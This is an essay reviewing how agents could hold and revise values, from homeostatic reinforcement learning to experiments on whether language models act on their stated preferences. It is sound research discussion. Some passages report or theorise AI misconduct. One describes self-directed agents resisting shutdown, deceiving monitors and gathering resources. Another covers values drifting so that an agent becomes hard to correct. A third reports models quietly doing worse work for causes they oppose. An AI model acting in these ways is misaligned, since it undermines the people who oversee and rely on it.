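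This prediction is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the fed mice that pressed a lever to switch on their own hunger neurons before eating. A defender could say that the light changed the brain's signal of need without changing the need itself, which doesn't happen in nature.

### What the set-point model explains

Hull's theory had difficulty explaining why animals worked for saccharin, which provides no energy. Keramati and Gutkin proposed that the brain estimates from taste and other sensations how much a food or drink will help the body, and calculates the reward from that estimate. Their model reproduced the result of an experiment in which thirsty birds learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for the same amount of water delivered directly to the stomach. The proposal would also explain why animals work for saccharin, since sweetness normally indicates energy.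 However, to explain why animals overeat very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin had to add a reward for taste that doesn't depend on need, so reward in their model is no longer only the reduction of drive.

The model also explains how an animal can act before a need arises. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature, but rats that repeatedly receive alcohol after the same signal come to resist the cooling. Simulated rats learned to do this too. Suppose the alcohol would lower a rat's temperature by 4 units, and drive is again the square of the distance. If the rat does nothing, its drive will reach 16. If it warms itself by 2 units beforehand, it will be 2 units too warm and then 2 units too cold, with a drive of 4 each time, which is better than reaching 16 once.

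Keramati and colleagues later applied the model to addiction in *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (2017). They proposed that cocaine quickly corrects a deviation from a set point, but that heavy use slowly moves the set point, so that the user needs more. The theory accounted for the increase in cocaine intake among rats with long access to the drug. New experiments on rats also confirmed some of its predictions, which is better evidence than a match with old results. However, the researchers inferred the set point for cocaine rather than measuring it.

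In *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis* (2024), Naoto Yoshida and colleagues trained neural networks to control simulated bodies with internal needs, and compared several ways of turning those needs into reward. Rewarding the agents for reducing drive worked best, and the trained agents changed their behaviour with the state of their bodies. The result shows that this rule can organise behaviour, but not that brains use it.

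The basic model does not fully explain the behavior of the rats that needed salt. In the model, salt becomes more rewarding as soon as the body needs it, but the lever's stored value changes only with new experience. The model also does not explain where set points come from. Evolution can supply them for temperature and energy, but is unlikely to supply them for an activity like carpentry.

### Seven weighted values in a simulated home

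Some designers have started from values that have little to do with the body. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ValuePlanner, an agent that chooses what to do in a simulated house when it has no assigned task. ValuePlanner is based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which groups human values into ten types. Some of these tend to conflict, such as the desires for stimulation and security.

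The researchers changed the list of values to suit an agent that lives alone. They kept pleasure, stimulation and achievement, and left out power, tradition and universalism (concern for everyone). They split security into care of the body and order in the house, and merged kindness and conformity into "stewardship", meaning looking after the home. They replaced self-direction, which they thought any autonomous agent already has, with "enrichment", the satisfaction of doing everyday things well.

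Each agent has a weight for each of these seven values, and together the weights define its personality. The worth of an action is the sum of its effects on the values, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose an agent gives stewardship a weight of 0.7 and pleasure 0.3. If cleaning the kitchen adds 5 units of stewardship and playing a game adds 6 units of pleasure, they are worth

cleaning: 0.7 × 5 = 3.5

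playing: 0.3 × 6 = 1.8

so it should clean. With the weights swapped, cleaning would be worth 1.5 and playing 4.2, so it should play. Repeating a similar action brings less and less, so that an agent doesn't wipe the same table all day.

ValuePlanner gives a language model the weights and a description of the house instead of calculating these sums for every possible action. The model proposes a list of goals, such as a clean kitchen or a full cup. A language model acting as a critic then looks for better ways to serve the weighted values, and the list goes through four rounds of revision. A conventional planning program turns each goal into a sequence of movements that the simulated house allows. If the program finds none, the language model has to correct the goal. After every success, the language model reconsiders the rest of the list and might combine two trips to the fridge.

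The researchers gave five personalities two starting conditions each, such as rested and full, or exhausted and hungry. They compared ValuePlanner with four other agents based on language models. ReAct decides one step at a time, Plan-and-Solve plans everything at the start, Reflexion revises its plans using written feedback, and D2A generates activities from a set of desires.

| Agent | Value gained | Match between behaviour and weights | Types of action |
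|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 7.60 | 0.81 | 7.3 |
| Reflexion | 11.48 | 0.76 | 10.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 11.80 | 0.79 | 10.6 |
| D2A | 11.91 | 0.75 | 10.1 |
| ValuePlanner | 17.08 | 0.80 | 16.1 |

A language model ranked each agent's priorities based on its actions, and the researchers checked how closely this ranking matched the agent's real weights. ValuePlanner's actions matched its weights no better than those of ReAct, the simplest agent. ValuePlanner gained more value, apparently because it did a wider range of worthwhile things. Much of this advantage came from the critic. Without it, ValuePlanner gained only 12.42, about the same as D2A.

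A language model also judged how much value each agent had gained. This is a little circular, because the critic's job was to make plans score well on that same measure. Zhang and colleagues also ran two small studies with people. In one, thirteen participants compared pairs of behaviour records, and their preferences largely agreed with the model's scores. In the other, people watched what ValuePlanner did and guessed its priorities much better than chance.

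Reconsidering after every success did not improve the agent's score. The agent gained slightly more without it (18.30, compared with 17.08), although the share of its actions that failed rose from 3% to 5%. Zhang and colleagues say the benefit of reconsidering is more coherent plans with fewer wasted trips. Kinny and Georgeff's experiment suggests another explanation for the scores, which is that a house with nobody else in it changes too slowly for such frequent reconsidering to help.

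### Are bodily drives enough?

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons not to build an agent from bodily drives alone. First, such an agent only reacts, so it eats when it is hungry and otherwise has nothing to do. Second, drives can't settle conflicts between aims unrelated to the body, such as achievement and pleasure. In one of their examples, an agent has to choose between steadying a vase that might fall and clearing up rubbish. An agent that responds only to low cleanliness would start with the rubbish.

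Set-point agents can do more than react to needs as they arise. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated rats acted before their temperature fell, and an agent with several set points can trade one need against another. The objection that these agents lack other aims is stronger. A set-point agent has no reason to finish a book unless someone gives it a set point for learning, and anyone who does so concedes that hunger and thirst are not enough. Juechems and Summerfield think people acquire set points of this kind for themselves.

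The experiment doesn't test either argument. All the agents in the comparison, including D2A, received descriptions of the same seven values, so none of them ran on bodily drives alone. ValuePlanner also keeps bodily needs, since one of its seven values is care of the body. An agent with an "achiever" personality slept first if it started out exhausted.

ValuePlanner's weights never change, so its reasoning about what to do can't lower the weight its designers gave to tidiness. It also lacks most of what Scheffler includes in valuing, such as being open to distress when the vase breaks and thinking that the distress is justified. A weight in a sum can still make an agent behave as if it cared about the house, which may be all a household robot needs.

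The computer scientist Chai and the philosopher Railton, in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), think that people typically set most of the goals of current AI systems from outside, as a passenger gives a driverless car its destination, and that the systems can choose only subgoals and plans. They see nothing in the idea of agency that requires this limit. Humans and other animals form and change their ultimate goals as well as their subgoals and plans. Fixed responses take less thought and work well in familiar situations, but they make an agent less able to adapt when circumstances change.

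### An agent that revises what it values

Campolo's 2023 essay, *Free agents*, proposes a way to remove the restriction. The agent has a map of possible states of the world and the actions that lead from one to another. Each state has a number that represents how desirable it is, and the agent tends to move towards states with higher numbers. The designer chooses the initial numbers, much as evolution made some experiences feel good to us and others bad.

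The agent can also perform "mental actions", such as copying information into a workspace, comparing it with a memory or storing the result. It learns to use them the same way it learns to use its other actions, because they help it reach desirable states. Combinations of mental actions amount to reasoning. Sometimes the agent stops acting on the world and only reasons, and it may then change the numbers.

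Suppose an agent like this scored dinner with bacon 8 and dinner with lentils 5. Ordinary planning could find it a quicker way to get the bacon. But if it reasoned about pigs and lowered the bacon's score to 2, it would pursue the lentils instead, so its reasoning would have changed its goal and not just how it reached it.

Campolo uses a robot to illustrate one way reasoning could change how an agent acts. The robot has rules for how to act and separate rules for storing beliefs about value. One silly rule makes it believe, after it first sees yellow, that yellow is the most important colour. At first this belief has no effect on what the robot does. But the robot also has a mechanism that compares its actions with its beliefs about value. When they don't match, the mechanism saves an action that fits the belief better, makes the robot take that action the next time the situation arises,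 and then makes it the default. A robot that used to choose red shoes ends up choosing yellow ones. To get a free agent, Campolo replaces the silly rule with reasoning that the agent has learned.

The story shows that a stored belief about value can come to control behaviour through ordinary automatic steps. But the designer installed the mechanism that makes actions fit beliefs, so the story doesn't show that such a belief can move an agent with no prior motive. A Humean could call that mechanism a built-in desire to do what one thinks best. Campolo also considers assuming that some beliefs by their nature change the agent's evaluation, and admits that this takes for granted what a critic would dispute.

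In another version, a person asks a language model what training objective would produce a more ethical model, trains a new model on the answer, and repeats the process. The person and the models together count as the agent. One reader of the essay objected that this only replaces one problem with another, because researchers would have to look for a safe process for learning goals instead of a safe set of goals, and many of them already do. Campolo replied that it may still be more useful to think about changing goals than about a single fixed one.

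*Free agents* doesn't specify how the numbers lead to actions, when the agent should stop to reason, or which reasoning should count. Campolo added a note in 2025 that the model describes the agent from the outside and leaves many details underspecified. A reader pointed out that a single number for each state gives the agent no way to record how unsure it is, which seems important for an agent that might be wrong about ethics. The agent also isn't guaranteed to start reasoning about values. In a very simple environment where its initial rules worked well enough, it might never learn to reason at all.

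### Adding up forces

A model that Campolo published in 2026 describes in more detail how reasoning competes with other motives. It starts with what Frankfurt called a wanton, an agent that has no preference about which of its motives moves it. Reflexes, habits, emotions and needs all act as forces on this agent. Each force is a vector, a list of numbers for how strongly it pushes towards each available action. The agent adds the vectors and takes the action with the highest total. Another of these forces is what seems to the agent worth doing, which reasoning can change.

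For example, suppose an animal in a maze can either seek food or drink, and it is much hungrier than it is thirsty. It has just found some water, so stopping for a sip seems worthwhile:

| Force | Seek food | Drink |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 5 | 0 |
| Thirst | 0 | 2 |
| What seems worth doing | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 6 |

The animal drinks. Without the judgement, the totals would be 5 and 2, and it would keep looking for food. In this model a judgement moves an agent directly, without a desire in between, but only because the designer counted judgements among the forces.

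Campolo is interested in agents that reasoning can *mainly* move. Roughly, this means that the agent would have acted differently without its reasoning, but not without any other one of the forces acting on it. The animal in the maze doesn't quite qualify. Without its thirst, the totals would have been 5 for looking for food and 4 for drinking, and it would have looked for food, so its drinking depended on its thirst as much as on its judgement. If the judgement had pushed towards drinking with a strength of 6, the animal would have drunk even without the thirst, and reasoning would have been the main cause.

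According to Campolo, an agent whose reasoning is general enough will eventually apply it to itself. It will notice that several forces move it, that one of them depends on its own reasoning, and that this reasoning could be mistaken. Acting on a reliable method of working out what is worth doing will then seem better to it than acting on whichever impulse is strongest. It will then have a preference about which of its motives should move it, so it will no longer be a wanton.

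This preference might not change what the agent does. Suppose a craving pushes towards a drug with a strength of 9, and the agent's judgement pushes against it with a strength of 4. The agent may conclude that it should follow its judgement, but the strengths are still 9 and 4, so it takes the drug, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. To resist, it would need some way to strengthen the judgement or weaken the craving, and the model doesn't include one.

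Campolo acknowledges that there is no formal account yet of how reasoning works, how an agent learns it, or how it produces the numbers. The model also has to measure hunger, habit and judgement on one scale. Campolo doesn't say where this scale comes from, though Shenhav would derive one from feelings.

### Would such agents agree about what matters?

The animal in the maze does not yet act morally, nor does an agent that merely prefers to be guided by its reasoning. Campolo's argument about moral action assumes that agents of a certain kind, once they know enough and have reasoned for long enough, agree about what is most worth doing, and that this includes reducing suffering and promoting wellbeing. Campolo has argued for this assumption elsewhere but does not defend it here. He thinks it is worth exploring even if it is uncertain, because it might suggest better ways to design moral agents.

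Readers of *Free agents* had already questioned this sort of agreement. One thought that the agent's starting values would matter far more than Campolo allowed, and gave the example of people with sociopathy, some of whom have reportedly become better at manipulating others after being taught to care about them, without any change in their values. Campolo answered that the agents would probably converge to some extent, and that experiments would be needed to find out how much.

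Campolo also cited moral progress over history as a sign that the values of intelligent beings are not arbitrary. Another reader replied that people have converged on Coca-Cola and jeans too. Human societies influence one another, so they may agree because a culture spread, not because each society reasoned its way to the same answer. Agents that reasoned in isolation would be a better test, but agents trained on human writing are not isolated from human opinion.

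Professional ethicists may be the closest thing to a human test of this assumption, and they still disagree about issues such as eating meat. Campolo could answer, perhaps rightly, that they haven't reasoned for long enough or are biased by what they like to eat. But the assumption becomes hard to test if any disagreement can count as a sign of too little reasoning.

### When revised values drift

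If reasoners don't all reach the same conclusions, an agent that can revise its values may end up with ones that nobody wanted. In *Free agents*, Campolo accepts that the agent could come to value something its designer never considered, but sees this mainly as an advantage. An agent given fixed values 500 years ago might have endorsed witch-hunts, whereas one that could reason about ethics might have objected to them. Campolo also expects that criminals and dictators would find such an agent hard to use, because its values would depend on many connected beliefs that they could not easily replace.

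The same feature would make a mistake harder to correct. Campolo grants that small adjustments after training might not work well on a free agent, and that changing its values could require retraining it from scratch. Whether that is reassuring or alarming depends on whether its values are good. Someone who buys a robot to clean the kitchen may also not want it to decide that it has better things to do.

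Campolo stresses that freedom of thought doesn't require freedom of action, since an agent that thinks freely could be a chatbot that only answers yes or no. This restriction would reduce the harm the agent could do directly while researchers studied its reasoning. It would help less with a robot or a driverless car, which is useful only because it can act.

Chai and Railton share some of Campolo's doubts about obedience. An agent that always does what its user wants will help a malicious user as readily as a decent one. They compare AI systems with children, who from the age of three or four begin to resist adults' requests that seem harmful or unfair. They think a safe agent needs some judgement of its own, guided by widely accepted principles such as those against deception, coercion and harm.

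But Chai and Railton are more worried than Campolo about what could go wrong. Artificial agents don't inherit evolved social emotions as children do. An agent that chooses its own subgoals might resist being switched off, deceive the people who monitor it or quietly gather resources, because each of these can help it achieve almost any goal. Chai and Railton therefore think the "upbringing" of such agents needs as much care as that of people, and that researchers have only begun to learn what it should involve.

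They also give artificial agents a motive for behaving well that doesn't depend on agreement about what is good. Whatever its goals, an agent will usually need security, resources and reliable information, and it can get these more easily in a society whose members restrain themselves and cooperate. It would also share our interest in preventing any one agent from dominating the rest. This hope is more modest than Campolo's and probably safer to rely on, but an agent powerful enough to dominate the others would have much less reason to restrain itself and cooperate.

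## Do language models act on the values they state?

ValuePlanner's designers knew what their agent valued because they set its value weights themselves. Nobody sets such weights in a large language model. Developers train it to predict text and then to give answers that people approve of, so researchers have to work out afterwards what it values, if anything.

Asking a model what it values is easy but not very informative. It may write that it values honesty because its training text contains many such statements by people, or because its developers rewarded that answer. Either way, the statement may have no effect on whether the model tells a user that his poem is bad. Researchers have looked for better evidence by checking whether a model's choices are consistent, whether the actions it chooses match its stated values, and whether altering something inside the model changes its choices.

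### Ranking five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models, including GPT-4o from 2024, which of two described outcomes they would prefer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers presented each pair in both orders in case the order influenced the answer.

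They then looked for a set of utilities, numbers for how strongly a model prefers each outcome, that would fit its answers. Each outcome has an average utility and a variance, which allows for answers that change from one occasion to the next. The chance that the model chooses x over y is

Φ((average of x − average of y) ÷ √(variance of x + variance of y))

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. Suppose x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.18. The result is 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the model should choose x 84% of the time.

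Larger models fitted this scheme better. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, for a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models did so for less than 1%. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

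GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly. So what a model claims to value can differ from what its choices imply, even before anyone looks at its conduct.

Nearly all of this evidence consists of answers to questions about imaginary situations, and such answers don't show whether a model would act on the choices it states. A model could answer consistently by drawing on what it has learned about how some type of person would answer. Mazeika and colleagues themselves used Llama 3.3 70B to simulate the preferences of more than 30 politicians and political groups. If a model can rank policies as a particular senator would, the ranking it gives by default may be that of the helpful assistant character its developers trained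 it to play.

A model's answers may also depend on how the question is worded. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and o3-mini, all from 2024 or 2025, on the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever saves several people but kills one, and on a version set on a footbridge. Varying the prompts among four wordings shifted the answers by 69 to 100 percentage points. The paper argues that no wording is neutral, because each could distort the answers in its own way. For example, asking for advice ("Should I pull the lever?") might make a model refuse to answer. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principles that models state with their choices in more detailed situations, including some that differ only in how they describe the same number of people being saved. Swapping the order of two options, as Mazeika and colleagues did, doesn't remove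 these effects of wording.

### Offering a model what it prefers

People may work harder for a prize they prefer. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven recent language models do the same: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus.

The researchers first repeated the ranking procedure with religions, animal species, countries and political policies. The choices were again consistent, as the fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing.

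Next, each model wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of each prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models then judged which piece of work was better, without being told which outcome the sponsor would fund.

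| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Added plea for effort, against no plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist", against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause, against no sponsor | 40.5% |

Chance would be 50%, so the preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to the work across 8,400 pairs. A plea for effort did improve the work, which shows that the models could do better and that the judges could tell. The improvement came partly from length, since a plea made the failure reports about 66 words longer and the judges tended to favour longer ones. But when Zhou and Ackerman compared features of the texts directly, they found no reliable difference between work for preferred and dispreferred outcomes.

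This is good evidence against treating a consistent ranking as a set of motives, but it doesn't show that the rankings never influence anything. A model might do its best whichever charity benefits, as a conscientious translator might, or it may have no reason to believe the sponsor exists. Zhou and Ackerman also mention 2026 work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A larger model might respond differently, since the seven models included some small ones and the earlier study found that larger models' open answers matched their rankings more closely.

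The results for harmful causes are harder to dismiss. Developers had probably trained models to oppose these causes, and the models did worse work for them even after the researchers had removed outright refusals. Nobody had told the models to do badly, so something about the described outcome affected their work, though this could have been a learned reaction to certain words.

### Stated values and chosen actions

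In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) compared what models claim to value with the actions they select. They asked about 56 values in each combination of 12 countries and 11 topics, such as health in Nigeria or work in India. In one task, a model rated how far it agreed with a value. In another, it chose between two actions, one that expressed the value and one that went against it. The researchers averaged the answers to eight wordings of each question. The models tested included GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.

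The main measure of agreement between the models' statements and choices was the F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match. It ranged from 0.179 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini. These scores are low even though statements and choices disagreed in only 14% to 19% of cases, because F1 is calculated only from cases in which the model rejected the value in at least one task, and the models accepted most values.

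Suppose a model accepts the value in both tasks in 82 cases out of 100, rejects it in both in 2, and gives conflicting answers in 16. Its F1 score is

(2 × 2) ÷ (2 × 2 + 16) = 0.20

If another model also gives 16 conflicting answers but rejects the value in both tasks 10 times, its score is

(2 × 10) ÷ (2 × 10 + 16) = 0.56

Both models match in 84% of cases, but that figure is also misleading. Two unrelated sets of answers that each accepted 90% of values would match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). So GPT-3.5-turbo's low score suggests that its rejections of values had little to do with the actions it chose, but it doesn't mean that the model contradicted itself most of the time.

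Some of the conflicts may also come from the test. In one example, a model disagreed with the value of social power at work in India, then chose to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and keep everyone to a schedule, which a manager who dislikes power might also do. When people from the relevant cultures checked a sample of 90 actions, they rated 88% correct, so faulty actions could account for a fair number of the mismatches.

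A more fundamental limitation is that the study compares two kinds of statement, because the model only picks a sentence about someone managing a team. Shen and colleagues accept that the forced choice may oversimplify real decisions and suggest letting models produce actions freely. Human values also predict behavior only moderately, but researchers in the human studies had reports or records of what people did.

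### Changing a model from the inside

A language model represents text as lists of numbers, called activations, which it revises in a series of layers before producing the next word. Mazeika and colleagues found that a simple formula could estimate an outcome's utility from these numbers, and that it worked better in larger models. This shows that the activations contain information about utility, but not that the model uses that information to choose.

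To find out, researchers can change the activations. In a method called steering, they collect activations for two contrasting kinds of text, such as answers that favour a quick benefit and answers that favour a later one. The difference between the averages gives a direction, and they add some multiple of it while the model is working:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction

Real models have thousands of activations, but in an example with only two, (2, 1), adding the direction (0.6, 0.8) multiplied by a strength of 5 would give (5, 5).

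*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses this method on choices between sooner and later benefits. It measures how much more likely the model is to give the long-term answer than the immediate one, on 20 prompts that weren't used to find the direction. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) reports that steering changed how often Qwen3, a 2025 model, chose the long-term option. The effect appeared at every layer the researchers tried. An equally large push in a random direction had a much smaller effect and didn't consistently shift choices the expected way, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the result.

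*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) identified a direction in a model's activations that controlled which of two tasks the model chose. The researchers added the direction at the words describing one task and subtracted it at the words describing the other. This worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other harmless, and a random direction had no effect. When they steered only one of two harmless tasks, they could reliably turn the model away from that task but could make the model only slightly more likely to choose it.

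Steering worked best at layer 23, but a formula for reading the model's preferences carried over best to new cases at layer 32. So the layer where a preference is easiest to read may not be the one where it most influences the choice.

These experiments are the best evidence that some internal states affect what models choose, because consistency and agreement could both exist without that influence. But the direction may represent something simpler than a preference. For example, steering along it might just make words about the future more likely, which would favour long-term answers without making the model more patient. Artificially strong steering may also have effects that the state doesn't normally have, and the Qwen3 researchers caution that they haven't identified the complete mechanism. A more demanding experiment would be to steer a model towards some outcome and then test whether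 it does better work when that outcome is the reward.

Retraining is another way to intervene. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, to reproduce the preferences of a simulated assembly of American citizens. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. However, the training targeted the choices themselves, so the increase doesn't show that a value behind them changed. When asked open questions, the retrained model named its highest-utility option only 30.0% of the time, compared with 36.6% before retraining.

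### Making values select the action

Some designers have tried to build the missing connection between values and action. *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that simulates particular people and chooses their actions based on the values that a situation brings out in them. The same values should lead to different behaviour at different times. For example, someone who generally likes to direct her own life may still want only to relax after an exhausting day. Like ValuePlanner, which a different team designed, the system uses Schwartz's theory.

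Ordinary language models are bad at balancing competing values. Researchers told GPT-4o to play a tired office worker who valued self-direction at 0.9 and pleasure less. It could go to the gym, eat, sleep or meet friends at a bar. With pleasure at 0.5 or below, it almost always went to the gym, and at 0.6 it still did so 93% of the time.

In the Context-Value-Action system, a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on records of real behaviour, proposes several actions that a person might take. A separate program, the verifier, then scores each action for how well it fits the person's values in that context, and the system selects the highest-scoring one. The researchers trained the verifier on real combinations of context, values and action, which avoids using a language model to check its own predictions about people.

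The records came from 15,571 users of Yelp, Reddit and Foursquare, and the researchers set aside 10% of them for testing. They compared the system with agents based on GPT-4o-mini and with versions of Qwen2.5-7B that had the training but not the verifier. The last column below shows how varied the simulated people's values were relative to those of the real users.

| Agent | Star ratings correct | Type of next place correct | Spread of values |
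|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, role-play | 35% | 5% | 10% too wide |
| GPT-4o-mini, four rounds of reasoning about values | 42% | 2% | 41% too narrow |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained, no verifier | 43% | 23% | 28% too wide |
| Context-Value-Action | 47% | 32% | 1% too wide |

More reasoning about values made the GPT-4o-mini agents less like a real population, apparently because it led them to exaggerate those values. After eight rounds, their values were only about half as varied as those of the real users, and their average positions had become more extreme.

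Adding the verifier gave better results than training alone, but the gains were fairly small, and the system was slightly worse than the reasoning agents at guessing the sentiment of a review (36% against 38%). The average spread can also hide errors that cancel out. The role-play agent's spread was about a quarter of the real figure for benevolence and two and a half times the real figure for achievement, but its average across all the values was 10% too wide. An automatic tool estimated everyone's values from their text, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the tool may be biased.

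In this system, a score for values helps determine the action because the designers built it that way. To test whether the values themselves matter, rather than the rest of the context, the researchers could keep the situation fixed, give the verifier another person's values and see whether the chosen action changes. Even if it did, this would not show that Qwen2.5-7B has values of its own, because the values would belong to the person the system was imitating.

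### Instructions that Claude wrote for itself

Campolo's proposal for agents that revise their values by reasoning would require a model whose own conclusions about what matters change what it does. In 2026 Campolo published a demonstration in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 was prompted to make the best case that some things matter and the best case that value is a human invention, and then decide how to act. It was also prompted to write instructions that would make a language model act on the conclusion.

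Claude's answer favoured the view that suffering is bad and flourishing good, but treated more specific moral claims as uncertain. The instructions told a model to reason carefully, be honest, avoid flattery and remain open to correction. When Campolo asked whether there were better options, Claude suggested shorter permanent instructions and trying to influence the principles its developer, Anthropic, uses in training.

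Campolo was most impressed that the instructions called for a process of reasoning rather than a fixed moral rule. But the prompt had told Claude to reflect on its whole reasoning process and suggested that acting on the conclusion might involve the reasoning itself. In an earlier conversation, Gemini 3 produced a fixed principle about maximising conscious wellbeing, but Campolo notes that he had not asked it to question its reasoning. The difference in prompts is therefore an obvious explanation for the different answers.

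Campolo doubts that safety training explains the moral conclusion, because an uncensored version of Claude Opus 4.7 gave a similar answer. That is a reasonable point against one explanation, but the uncensored model was still trained on a great deal of moral philosophy. Campolo's full procedure would start with either a model trained only to predict text in the usual way or a new one trained without ethical philosophy and politics. Campolo doesn't know which would work better and thinks both are worth trying. Researchers would then train the model on problems unrelated to ethics before asking it what matters. The demonstration covers only the later request for reasoning and instructions.

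It is a single prompted example, and Campolo did not measure whether the instructions changed Claude's behaviour. A controlled test would need many conversations, several models and prompts that don't hint at the desired answer. Researchers would give models new tasks under different conditions: the instructions a model had written, instructions of equal length based on the opposite conclusion, a plain request to reason carefully, or no instructions. Some tasks should include cases where acting on the conclusion has a downside, such as telling a user something unwelcome. The people or models judging the responses should not know which instructions the model had received.

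If models followed the opposite instructions just as readily, the test would only show that they do what they are told. It would be more interesting if a model kept acting on its own conclusion when later instructions went against it, but changed its behaviour when someone showed it a mistake in the argument.

### Are any of these states desires?

On one theory, a desire is a disposition to do whatever one believes will bring something about, so having a desire doesn't require feeling anything. Chai and Railton describe agency in similar terms. The basic capacities they list include representing one's surroundings, having goals, expecting some actions to turn out better than others, choosing, planning and learning from surprises. Each capacity comes in degrees, and they are willing to call even a robot vacuum cleaner a very limited agent.

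On this view, the strongest evidence that a model has a desire comes from how it carries out a task. Suppose a coding agent has to get a program running and finds that a file is missing. It may look for a copy, write a new file or change the program so that it doesn't need the file. The goal of getting the program running would explain all three, much as the intention to get an ingredient explains a trip to the shop or to a neighbour. The goal came from a user, but people also take on goals because someone asked them to. The steering experiments also show that internal states can influence which tasks a model chooses.

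The case against calling most of these states desires is that they affect behavior too little. The rankings of countries and policies did not make models work harder, so the action-based theory gives little reason to count them as desires. Rewording a question can also reverse a model's answer, and a new instruction can give it a different character to play. Human preferences shift with wording too, but a person who wants her daughter to be safe will usually want that however the question is worded. A defender could answer that a model has whatever desires its current character has, for as long as it plays that character. This is possible, but such desires would be much less stable than most human desires.

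If desire requires a disposition to feel pleasure, as other theories hold, none of these experiments can show whether models have desires. On Schroeder's theory, which ties desire to learning from reward, the answer might depend on whether a model is still learning. Developers often use reward in training, but a model that stops changing after release may lack the kind of learning the theory requires.

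The models' poor work for harmful causes may be the most promising sign of a lasting aversion, since it appeared without an instruction and affected more than a choice between two sentences. Researchers could test whether the aversion depends on the outcome by adapting the devaluation experiments with rats. They could tell a model that the harmful cause will receive nothing, whoever wins, but leave the cause's description in the prompt. If the work improved, the aversion would depend on what the model expected its work to bring about. If the work stayed poor, the description alone would probably be triggering the poor work, as a lever triggers a habit in a trained rat.
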